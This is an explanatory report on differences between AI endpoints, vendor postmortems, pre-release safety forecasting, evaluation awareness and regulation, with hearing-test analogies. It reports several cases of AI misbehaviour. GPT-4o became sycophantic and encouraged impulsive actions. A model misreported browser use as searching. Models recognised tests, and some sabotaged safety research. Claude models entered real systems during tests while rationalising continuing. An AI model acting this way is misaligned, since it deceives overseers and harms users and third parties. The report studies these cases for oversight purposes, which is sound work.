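| GPT-4o, protective | 0.29 | 2.39 |
| GPT-5, harmful | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| GPT-5, protective | 5.05 | 3.22 |

A test through the endpoint would have made GPT-4o look considerably worse than the product people were using, and GPT-5 slightly better. The evidence is much stronger for GPT-4o. From the published standard errors, the 95% confidence interval for its gap in harmful behaviour runs from about 1.4 to 9.2. For GPT-5, the intervals for both gaps include zero. (This calculation treats the conversations as separate samples. Matching those with the same opening message might narrow the intervals.)

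The length of the test mattered too. GPT-4o's endpoint at first showed far more delusion reinforcement and escalation than the chat interface, but the two had converged after about 15 turns. A five-turn test would have overstated how much they differ over a long conversation.

Kirgis and colleagues list possible causes, including different system prompts, filters, tools, training and precision. ChatGPT may also pass sensitive conversations to another model, and there is no sign that the endpoint does the same. The researchers reached the endpoints through OpenRouter, an intermediary that forwards requests, which could also contribute to the differences. The two human graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.52 for the overall scores), but the main results held with either grader's scores.

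The audit also found that the behaviour of GPT-5's endpoint changed greatly between August and October 2025. In August, an earlier test with the same 14 opening messages had recorded about ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour. In October, protective behaviour was far more common. GPT-4o's endpoint gave similar results in both months, so a change in the test procedure probably does not explain the difference. The GPT-5 endpoint's name ends in "latest", and OpenAI says that it points to whichever version ChatGPT currently uses. Customers could therefore expect changes, but they could not tell from the name when one had happened.

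### Spoken and typed requests

*Not the Same Protector* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) included voice apps in a similar comparison. The researchers tested four models through voice apps, text apps and developer access, using one scenario in which a distressed user reports an injury after a fight. They collected 30 responses for each combination of model and route and recorded whether each response told the user to seek medical care and whether it asked about the user's safety or injuries.

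Every response in the text apps and through developer access advised medical care. The table gives the other results as counts out of 30.

| Model | Advised care, voice app | Asked about safety, developer access | Asked about safety, text app | Asked about safety, voice app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 25 | 0 | 23 | 22 |
| Gemini | 25 | 0 | 28 | 8 |
| GPT | 21 | 0 | 4 | 15 |
| Grok | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

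Grok's drop from 30 to 10 is far too large to be chance. The drops from 30 to 25 for Claude and Gemini are borderline on their own, though all four models showed a drop. Shorter spoken answers don't fully explain the pattern, because GPT's typical voice and text answers were about equally long. Some of the drop may come from the coding rules, which count a question such as "Have you had anyone check that out?" as asking about safety rather than advising care.

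The zeros for developer access are hard to interpret because, for Gemini, GPT and Grok, the researchers used different models there from those in the apps, so both the route and the model changed. Claude is a better comparison because Sonnet 5 answered on all three routes, but its developer interface couldn't accept audio. The researchers instead sent it a transcript with measurements of the speaker's voice, which may have affected the answers. They also reached GPT's app versions through an interface designed for work tasks, not the ordinary chat window.

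The audit used only one scenario, so its results can't show how these products respond to other emergencies. The researchers also note that more advice isn't always better, since telling someone to cut off contact may be presumptuous when the model has no information about the relationship.

### One Gemini name, two routes

In June 2026, a researcher working alone sent the same 100 harmful requests to Google's own endpoint and to OpenRouter at the same time, using the model name gemini-3.1-pro-preview on both. Eleven other AI models graded the answers. By the graders' median figures, the model complied with 57% of the requests through OpenRouter and 12% through Google. Sampling error with 100 requests is about 12 percentage points either way, so chance can't explain the 45-point gap.

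Sending the requests at the same time ruled out a change between test days. In a later test, the researcher switched off Google's adjustable safety filters and compliance hardly changed, so those filters are an unlikely cause. Hidden instructions, other settings or different weights could still explain the difference. Two routes within OpenRouter behaved differently even though both returned the same dated version of the model. But OpenRouter supplied the labels for those routes, and an outsider can't confirm whether they are accurate.

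This shows that one model name can cover very different refusal behaviour, but the test involved only one name, one intermediary and one answer per request. When the researcher repeated it through OpenRouter three days later, 36 of the 100 outcomes changed, although the total stayed at 57. The same dated version's compliance rate, measured automatically, then fell to 19% within twelve days of the first test. The system prompt came from earlier research, so none of these rates describes ordinary use.

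### Missing version records

A clinic can use the serial number on an audiogram to trace a doubtful result to a particular machine. An AI auditor would need a similar identifier to connect a developer's published safety test with the model that answers a request.

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) looked for such records at nine developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven hosts. They define a silent update as a change that materially affects users and has no public notice tying it to a named version and date. Their scorecard covers public documents, terms of service and what a customer can see through ordinary access.

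| What the developer provides | Developers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Dated or versioned model names | 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 |
| A list showing which version each general name currently points to | 2 |
| The exact version that took the safety tests | 1 |
| A way for outsiders to tie a response to the tested version | 0 |

The same model name can refer to many versions. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" while the model behind it went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for models named "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Developers can request a version called "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the report doesn't state whether that version produced the published results.

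Anthropic came closest, stating in its report on Claude Opus 4.7 that the tests used the final released version. But some of the report's results for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Customers also cannot check that the weights, system prompt and filters behind a response match those tested. None of the seven developers with both a chatbot and developer access disclosed which dated version the chatbot was running.

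Better records are technically possible. The host Replicate identifies each version by a content hash, a code calculated from the files that changes if they do. An auditor can note the hash during a test and request the same version later. Customers still have to trust that the host runs the version it names, but a test like DiFR could check this for an open-weight model. Of the seven hosts, only Together published the precision at which it runs each model.

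Contracts can hinder outside checks. Six of the nine developers have terms that prohibit benchmarking or restrict competing uses in ways that might cover benchmarking. Cohere had one of the highest transparency scores but explicitly prohibits benchmarking with its service.

One person scored all the companies and a co-author then checked the evidence behind the scores. This is less reliable than having two people score independently. The scorecard also measures only what companies disclose, and a developer may well serve exactly the version it tested but have no public way to prove it.

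*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, reached the same conclusion from the documentation of seven developers and six hosts. None of the 13 provided a complete public link between a tested model and the served system. The two samples probably overlap, so the confirmation is only partly independent. The paper also reports small tests in which behaviour varied between endpoints, between languages and over 30 days. Without version records, the researchers could not attribute these differences to a particular cause.

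### How common and how harmful the differences are

These audits show that services under the same model name can behave differently, sometimes very differently, and that outsiders can seldom find out why. They do not show how often this happens, because the researchers chose well-known models, accessible hosts and prompts likely to expose a problem. Many DeepSeek V4 Pro hosts matched the reference, which suggests that large differences are far from universal.

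To estimate how common serious differences are, auditors would need a large random sample of endpoints, preferably weighted by how many people use each one. If they tested only 20 random endpoints and found serious differences on two, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. They would also need to repeat the tests, because an endpoint that matches in August may not match in October.

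The harm is even harder to estimate. A host that cuts off long answers may only annoy its customers, while a voice app that leaves out medical advice could delay treatment for a head injury. Lee and colleagues counted how often the advice appeared. Finding out whether its absence hurts anyone would require following real users, which none of these audits did.

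## Incidents, and test results compared with live use

An outside auditor can seldom find out why an AI service has changed, but the company that runs it can search its own logs and code. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published what they found after something went wrong. OpenAI has also compared predictions made before a release with how its models behaved afterwards.

### Three faults in serving Claude

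In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces the complaints to three overlapping faults. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs) and aims for the same quality on all of them.

The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming version that accepts much longer texts. It began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests between servers increased the share, which peaked at 16% on 31 August.

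The second fault, a wrong setting on the TPU servers, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. As a result, some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The third fault also occurred on TPUs. Before choosing each token, the software narrows the choice to the most probable ones. It found these with a fast, approximate method that, for some batch sizes, could drop the most probable token. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 90% and "Lyon" 6%, dropping "Paris" makes "Lyon" the likely answer. Ordinary rounding differences matter mainly when two tokens are nearly tied, but this fault could remove a token that was much more probable than the rest. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the fault, and engineers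 removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the cause. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and thinks it probably affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

How likely customers were to be affected depended on which service they used. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool. On Amazon's service, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%, or one in 250,000. An auditor who tested Sonnet 4 through Google would almost certainly have found nothing wrong. The routing was also "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. Repeating a question in the same conversation would therefore have been a poor check, like repeating a hearing test on the same faulty phone.

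Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations did not detect the decline. The company says they were not sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If 16% of requests go to the wrong server and accuracy on those requests falls by 10 percentage points, overall accuracy falls by only 1.6 points. That is less than the sampling error in a test of 1,000 questions with a normal score of 90%, which is about 1.9 points either way. If only 0.8% of requests are misrouted, as was the case initially, overall accuracy falls by less than a tenth of a point.

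User reports were hard to interpret too, since each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. Anthropic has since written tests that better distinguish working set-ups from broken ones, and it now runs quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also replaced the approximate method with an exact one that is slightly less efficient.

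### Product changes in Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a second round of complaints, in spring 2026, to three changes in the software around the model, not to chips. The API that developers call directly was unaffected, so a test run through it would have found no fault while users of the product were getting worse results.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium to shorten long waits. Its tests had measured slightly worse results and much shorter delays, and the company judged this a good trade. Users disagreed that the loss was small enough to accept, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

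The second change was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the software delete it at every later turn as well, so Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug passed code reviews, automated tests and internal use. It appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, and two unrelated experiments inside the company made it harder to reproduce.

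The third change, on 16 April, added to the system prompt a line limiting the length of Claude's messages. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss. When Anthropic later removed lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the length limit on 20 April.

InfoQ (2026), a software trade publication, reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from studying code first towards editing it straight away. Records of ordinary work avoid the artificial prompts of a benchmark, but the work may change from month to month, so the comparison is less controlled. Anthropic's account supports the reported symptoms, but not every claim in the analysis.

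Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the same version as the public. It also promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to gradually release changes that might reduce quality.

### The GPT-4o update

All the Claude problems came from the software and settings around the model. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o changed the model itself, and the company's tests before release didn't cover the behaviour that caused trouble.

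OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks the company ran before release. Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality. Safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, but also high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Experts tried the model by hand. Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of ChatGPT users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users.

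The automated results generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead and completed the release on 25 April. The released model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the problem and began restoring the previous version the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

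OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its researchers had discussed the risk. It had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that guided training, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. If ratings helped make the model more agreeable, favourable ratings in the user trial were poor evidence that nothing had gone wrong. Similarly, two clinics that used the same wrong reference value for an earphone could get matching results without detecting the error.

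The trial tested the real product with real users. Field testing therefore isn't enough if the testers record the wrong outcome. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests and said it would block a release over behavioural concerns even when the numbers look good.

### Forecasts from past conversations

Most safety tests use prompts that someone wrote or selected because they were likely to cause trouble. A model may fail 5% of these, but that doesn't show how often it will fail in ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's attempt to estimate the ordinary rate directly:

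1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, from users who allow this use of their data.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the unreleased model write the next answer.
4. Have another model grade the answers for known kinds of misbehaviour, and use the rates as forecasts.
5. After the release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare.

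The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. In 12 of the 13 comparisons where a behaviour's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the behaviour would become more or less common. OpenAI's usual tests, built from difficult past prompts, were right in 7, about the number expected by chance.

Forecasting the actual rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real figures, although they had updated their software after the release. They had also registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat a much simpler forecast, which assumed that every rate would stay as it was for the previous model. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average, so the results did not support the hypothesis.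 It did do better where rates changed substantially, coming closer in 8 of 11 categories.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer again in conversations from its own deployment. The model and the kind of conversation then matched real use, so any remaining gap had to come from the simulated surroundings. Most of the largest errors came from this source. The researchers estimate that with perfectly simulated surroundings, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. They suspect that the software for generating the answers differed from ChatGPT's, and they have since corrected this.

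Rates of misbehaviour also varied within a single model's deployment, typically by more than they changed from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of the variation within a deployment. A forecast's accuracy can therefore change from month to month.

The same grading model scored the forecasts and the real conversations, so the two rates can agree even if the model misses half of all deceptive answers. The sample also leaves out business customers, developer access, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. A simulation of one million conversations is also likely to miss very rare failures, since a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in it.

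Agents are harder to simulate because their tools act on files and websites that change. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model make up the tools' replies, and gave it a copy of the original files and records of past replies to work from. A judge model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the judge, and another judge might notice differences that GPT-5.4 does not.

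Outside auditors without access to OpenAI's logs can make forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, which is a modest result.

### Feigned hearing loss

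People taking a hearing test sometimes have a reason to do badly, such as a compensation claim or military service. *Clinical Tests of Hearing—III* (1909) described simulated deafness as increasingly common in Britain since the Workmen's Compensation Acts. *Diagnostic utility of Stenger test* (Arslan, Edizer and colleagues, 2014) cites estimates that under 2% of the general population exaggerate a hearing loss, compared with 10% to 50% of military personnel and 9% to 34% of industrial workers in legal cases.

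An audiologist can use the Stenger test to catch some people who feign hearing loss, when they report much poorer hearing in one ear. The test works because a person who receives the same tone in both ears at different loudness notices only the louder one.

Suppose a patient has a threshold of 0 dB HL in the right ear and claims one of 60 dB HL in the left. The tester, following the method in Interacoustics' *Stenger test* (2026), might play the tone at 10 dB HL in the right ear and 50 dB HL in the left at the same time. If the loss is genuine, the patient hears only the right tone and presses the button. If the left ear is good, the patient hears a single tone there and may not press, to keep up the claim. Not pressing counts as a positive result, because the tone in the right ear was loud enough to hear by itself and an honest patient would have responded.

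Arslan and colleagues tested 474 young men who appeared to have a profound or total hearing loss in one ear. Their reference was the auditory brainstem response, an electrical response to clicks that a tester can record without the patient's cooperation. It showed that 28 of the men heard better than they had reported. The Stenger test was positive for 16 of these 28 and for only 2 of the 446 whose loss was genuine. So 16 of the 18 positive results were correct, but the test missed 12 of the 28 false losses. The published sensitivity of 99% refers to confirming genuine losses, while the sensitivity for detecting false ones is 57%. An earlier study of 200 military candidates, *Efficiency of Stenger test in confirming profound, unilateral pseudohypacusis* (Durmaz, Karahatay and colleagues, 2009), found a detection rate of 70%.

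A positive result doesn't prove that a patient is lying, as Interacoustics also points out, because some patients sincerely believe that they can't hear. Bell, Westcott and Jedrzejczak (2025), in *A Critique of the Stenger Test*, would abolish the test unless researchers can give it an objective basis. They suggest, but have not tested, that a tone in the poorer ear may tighten the muscles of both middle ears, so that the patient really can't hear the tone in the good ear. This hypothesis would not explain why 16 of the 18 men with positive results had brainstem responses to sounds that they had reported not hearing. Their objection to accusing patients is stronger, since neither the Stenger test nor brainstem responses can show what a patient intends.

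### Models that recognise a test

A patient who feigns deafness looks worse than they are. With AI models, the usual worry is that they will recognise a safety test and look better. The effect on a test result depends on how often this happens:

measured rate = *a* × rate when the model recognises a test + (1 − *a*) × rate when it does not

Here *a* is the share of test cases that the model recognises. Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time in ordinary use but only 0.1% of the time when it recognises a test. If it recognises 27% of the cases, the measured rate is 0.76%. If it recognises 99%, the measured rate is 0.11%, about a ninth of the rate in ordinary use.

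Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a conversation was a test. They also searched the original model's reasoning for remarks about being tested for alignment, and for remarks about how someone might be overseeing or grading it.

| Source of the conversations | A separate copy calls it a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning considers oversight |
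|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100.00% | 1.20% | 76.03% |

The first column shows that the model *can* recognise nearly every conventional test when asked, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It doesn't show that the model considered whether it was being tested during the test, or that its behaviour changed. The other columns are closer to what testers need to know, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Conversations from real use largely avoid the problem, which is a strong argument for OpenAI's method even where its forecasts are inaccurate.

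The number of remarks a model makes about being tested can be hard to interpret. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports about 30% more of these remarks than for Opus 4.6 in the company's automated audit. According to the summary in *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic attributes the increase mainly to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them, not to a large change in how the model reasons about tests.

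The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tried to make its tests harder to recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed sabotage. A preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 was less likely than Sonnet 4.5 to mention being tested, but both could distinguish test scenarios from real use when asked. In a separate check of the simulated coding environment, none of the models could reliably tell its session records from real ones. The models may therefore recognise the tests more from the scenarios than from the software.

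In a later round, UK AISI tested whether models would continue sabotage attempts. Mythos Preview actively did so 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3% and Opus 4.7 never. AISI advises interpreting these figures cautiously because models increasingly recognise tests. Opus 4.7 may have scored zero because it is less inclined to sabotage or because it recognised the test more often.

### A simulation that was not sealed

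Some models behave worse when they think they are in a test. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts stated that the environment was a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests, internet access was in fact available. Anthropic later identified a fourth incident, which brought the total to seven test runs. (A separate incident at AISI had a different cause, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains, because the testers there had given the model internet access on purpose.)

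A clinic can measure the noise in its test room instead of assuming the room is quiet. Similarly, the testers here could have checked from inside the environment whether any outside address responded. Until someone makes such a check, "sealed simulation" describes only what the testers intended.

Anthropic at first said the models had acted as they did because they believed everything was simulated, but later withdrew that explanation as too confident. Its researchers had restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and edited the evidence the model saw, which is perhaps the nearest thing in AI testing to the Stenger test. Clearer signs of a real environment made the model more willing to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been interpreting the evidence in whatever way allowed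 it to continue. However, AI testing has no good equivalent of the brainstem response. Analyses of the model's internal activity gave only weak evidence that its statements might not match its internal state.

Anthropic then rebuilt the situation as a real simulation. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true. The test doesn't measure what they would do if they wrongly believed this. Anthropic also warns that the rates may be too high, because the model that ran the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

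### From single failures to rates

A single well-documented failure proves that such a failure can happen. AISI could not yet be certain what the model in its own incident had believed, but it concluded that "the behaviour was possible" (quoted in Constellation Research, 2026). Even one case can justify changing a risk assessment. After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

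A case report can also establish how a failure happened, provided the company tests its explanation. Anthropic traced the 3% drop in Claude Code to a line in the system prompt by removing lines one by one and measuring the result. OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o episode is less certain. It attributes the episode to a combination of several training changes, but calls this an early assessment.

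Anthropic could count misrouted requests because its own systems had handled them, so the peak of 16% is a real rate for one fault in one model. It doesn't help estimate how often AI services in general develop such faults, because companies choose what to publish and users have to notice a problem before anyone investigates. A company that has published no postmortem may have had fewer faults, or may not have found them.

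Searching more records does not necessarily produce a rate either. Anthropic eventually scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents of similar severity. Dividing seven runs by 481 million would give a tiny number with little meaning, because most of those transcripts did not involve a model with open internet access and instructions to break into something. A meaningful rate would divide by the number of runs where the same thing could have happened.

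Postmortems also give a one-sided picture of the tests, since they describe only the faults the tests missed. The public would read the same three reports whether a company's tests had caught 97 of 100 faults before release or none of three. To tell these cases apart, companies would have to publish the faults their tests caught, or plant known faults in a copy of the system and count how many the tests detect.

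## What an approval or certificate can cover

Postmortems cannot show how often tests catch faults, so an approval has to rest on tests designed for the claim it covers. Medical regulators have long experience of matching tests to claims. In September 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Apple's Hearing Aid Feature, software that turns AirPods Pro 2 into hearing aids. The case resembles an AI service because the earphone is part of the treatment, so if it plays 5 dB too quietly, the wearer gets 5 dB less sound.

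### Apple's Hearing Aid Feature

Innolitics' *Hearing Aid Feature (HAF)* reproduces the FDA's decision summary. Apple applied in December 2023 through the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices. Nine months later, the FDA granted the request and created a new category, air-conduction hearing aid software. Apple's product is for adults who believe they have mild to moderate hearing loss.

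An iPhone app reads the user's audiogram and calculates how much to amplify each frequency. Software inside the AirPods then amplifies the sound, and the user can adjust the overall amplification, the tone and the balance between the ears. Although Apple's product is only software, the bench tests also covered the earphones. Their maximum output was 106 dB SPL, against a legal limit of 117, and they delayed sound by about 3 milliseconds, against a limit of 15.

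The main trial involved 118 adults at three US sites and lasted about a month. Half set up their AirPods themselves, and audiologists set up the AirPods for the other half using a standard clinical formula. At the end, everyone rated the benefit on a questionnaire scored from 7 to 35. Apple had set a margin of 3 points in advance as the smallest difference that would matter to a patient.

The self-fitted group averaged 25.5 points and the professionally fitted group 26.6. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.05 to 2.39 points, which is within the agreed margin. Without one participant enrolled by mistake, the interval runs from 0.01 to 2.46, so self-fitting was measurably worse in that analysis, but still by less than the margin.

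Results differed between the sites by more than chance would explain. At the largest site, self-fitted users scored about 1.5 points higher than the others, and at the other two they scored about 3 points lower. Age, sex, hearing and wearing time did not account for this. The FDA judged the difference clinically unimportant, which is a generous reading when 3 points is the margin itself. (The site sizes in the summary add up to 102 participants, not 118, so a reader cannot check the average from them.)

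Both groups in the trial wore AirPods Pro 2, so it compared two ways of setting up the same earphones and provides little evidence about how AirPods compare with ordinary hearing aids. Apple also excluded people with any hearing threshold above 60 dB HL from 250 to 3000 Hz, or above 65 dB HL at 4000 Hz, because the AirPods could not amplify enough for them. A buyer who only assumes their hearing loss is moderate may fall outside those limits.

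Audiologists measured the audiograms for both groups, but many buyers will use Apple's own Hearing Test. Apple therefore ran the fitting formula on both the clinical audiograms and the Hearing Test results of 173 people with mild to moderate hearing loss. More than 98% of the differences in amplification were within 5 dB, above the 90% Apple had required. This shortcut is sensible because Hearing Test results closely matched audiologists' measurements in Apple's other trial. But the 118 participants did not go through the full sequence a buyer follows at home, from the hearing test to daily use.

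### Conditions and planned changes

The FDA attached special controls, which are conditions for every product in the new category. Developers must use "representative, compatible hardware" to test how users customise the software, and they need clinical data for self-fitting methods. Bench tests must verify that the earphones' amplified output is calibrated, and usability tests must show that people can use the product with only the written directions. Developers must also document what happens if a component fails and how the software interacts with the earphones' other audio functions. The label must list compatible hardware by model or specification.

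The summary doesn't define "representative". Apple tested one earphone model, the only one the summary names. A company whose software ran on fifty models would have to argue that a few of them represented the rest. The studies of phones and earphones in earlier sections suggest that this would be difficult.

Apple also got advance approval for some future changes, through a predetermined change control plan. The plan lets Apple raise the maximum amplification, widen the frequency range and add settings for particular surroundings without a new application. Each change must stay within agreed limits, which the public summary does not give, and must be tested for equivalence to the authorised version. Apple must also publish a version history and tell users what has changed. The plan covers the amplification but not new earphones.

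The FDA's summary of the 2024 authorisation names only the AirPods Pro 2, and Apple released the Pro 3 in September 2025, so any authorisation of the Pro 3 must rest on some other decision or evidence. Kim and Thibodeau (2026), in *Electroacoustic Verification Comparison of AirPods Pro 2nd and 3rd Generations*, nonetheless write that the 2024 authorisation covered both generations.

Kim and Thibodeau compared the two generations with a conventional Phonak hearing aid, using three typical audiograms. The Pro 3 had a higher maximum output than the Pro 2 at most frequencies in a coupler, but it often did worse in a real ear. With speech at an ordinary level, the Pro 2 came within 3 dB of the hearing aid at 4000 Hz for all three audiograms, while the Pro 3 fell 10 to 14 dB short. For a moderate loss, both generations were 17 dB below the hearing aid at 750 and 1000 Hz.

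The researchers suspect that the Pro 3's redesigned tips let sound leak out, although the ear had passed the fit test. They used only one ear, one tip size and one unit of each device, so other people might get quite different results. The hearing aid is also an imperfect benchmark, since some users prefer less amplification than the clinical formula prescribes. But the experiment shows that a good coupler result for a new model cannot replace a test in real ears.

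### Standards for consumer hearing tests

Most hearing apps have no authorisation like Apple's, but a developer can follow a voluntary standard. CTA's *Four Frequency Pure Tone Average Testing Methodology and Reporting Metrics* (2023), from the US trade body for consumer electronics, sets out elements of a test method and common terms for the results. ANSI's *Pure Tone Average Testing Methodology and Reporting Metrics* (2023) lets manufacturers decide whether to comply.

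The app developer Mimi has declared that its test meets the CTA-2118 standard. Mimi's *Understanding CTA-2118* (2025) explains that the standard covers test conditions and a single result for each ear, the same four-frequency average that Apple used in its Hearing Test trial. The announcement doesn't list the phones or earphones the declaration covers. In the trial that Vercammen and Strelcyk describe, Mimi's results differed from clinical ones by 9 to 21 dB, depending on the headphones and the frequency. Mimi may have improved the test since, but a buyer can't tell from the declaration whether it applies to their equipment.

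An average of four frequencies can also hide large errors. The substituted earphones that Patel and colleagues used were about 15 dB too loud at 500 Hz and 7 dB too quiet at 4000 Hz. If they had been correct at 1000 and 2000 Hz, the error in the average would have been (−15 + 0 + 0 + 7) / 4, or −2 dB, and an app with those earphones would have looked very accurate by this measure. But a hearing aid set from its audiogram would amplify low frequencies too little and high ones too much.

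Standards also change. Apple's bench tests used the 2017 edition of a CTA standard for sound amplifiers, and CTA's *Wearable Sound Amplifier Performance Criteria* (2025) has since updated the measures and target values. A certificate should therefore name the edition of the standard as well as the hardware.

### European and American rules for AI

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes in detail how developers can meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, and developers may show compliance in other ways. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for these models took effect in August 2025, with enforcement to begin a year later.

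The Code's safety chapter applies to model developers, not to AI systems, but signatories recognise that they should consider, as far as they can foresee it, the software around the model and the computing power available when it runs. One appendix covers elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the requirement: elicitation must match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the context in which the developer expects people to use it. Testers might do this by adapting the scaffold, the tools or the computing power.

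This approach suits tests of dangerous capabilities. If a model cannot help build a weapon with good tools and no safeguards, a compressed copy in a plain chat window probably can't either. This upper limit carries over to other configurations much better than a refusal rate does, because a system prompt or a filter can raise or lower the refusal rate. However, the limit holds only until someone builds a better scaffold.

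The European Commission's Code requires a developer to report, before releasing a model, why the model's risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that argument would no longer hold. The developer must update the report if something materially undermines the argument, such as new tools, more computing power or a new use. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must complete a full new assessment before releasing the change. Developers must also update reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed.

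The Code sets no numerical threshold for "materially". If a developer moves a service from 16 bits to 4 and its compliance with jailbreaks rises by 4 percentage points, developers could reasonably disagree about whether the rise is material or just noise. Abraham and Bucknall note that rules for AI often depend on terms such as "material" or "substantial" change without defining them clearly. They propose separate triggers for changes in capability, drift in behaviour and changes to components.

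A single threshold for every risk would be arbitrary, because 4 points matter far more for advice on weapons than for insults. But developers could set a limit for each risk in advance, as Apple did for amplification. These limits would fit in the report next to the conditions it already lists under which the safety argument fails.

The Code also requires outside evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes two exceptions: when the developer has already shown the model to be comparably safe, and when a reasonable search finds no evaluator. METR (2025), a nonprofit evaluator, based a template for company safety frameworks on the Code. The template's standards for evaluations include external validity, which means that a result holds outside the test. Neither document sets an equivalence margin for checking this.

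Companies that modify someone else's model are a harder case. Under the AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk AI system becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not plan for it and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. For general-purpose models, under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company normally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

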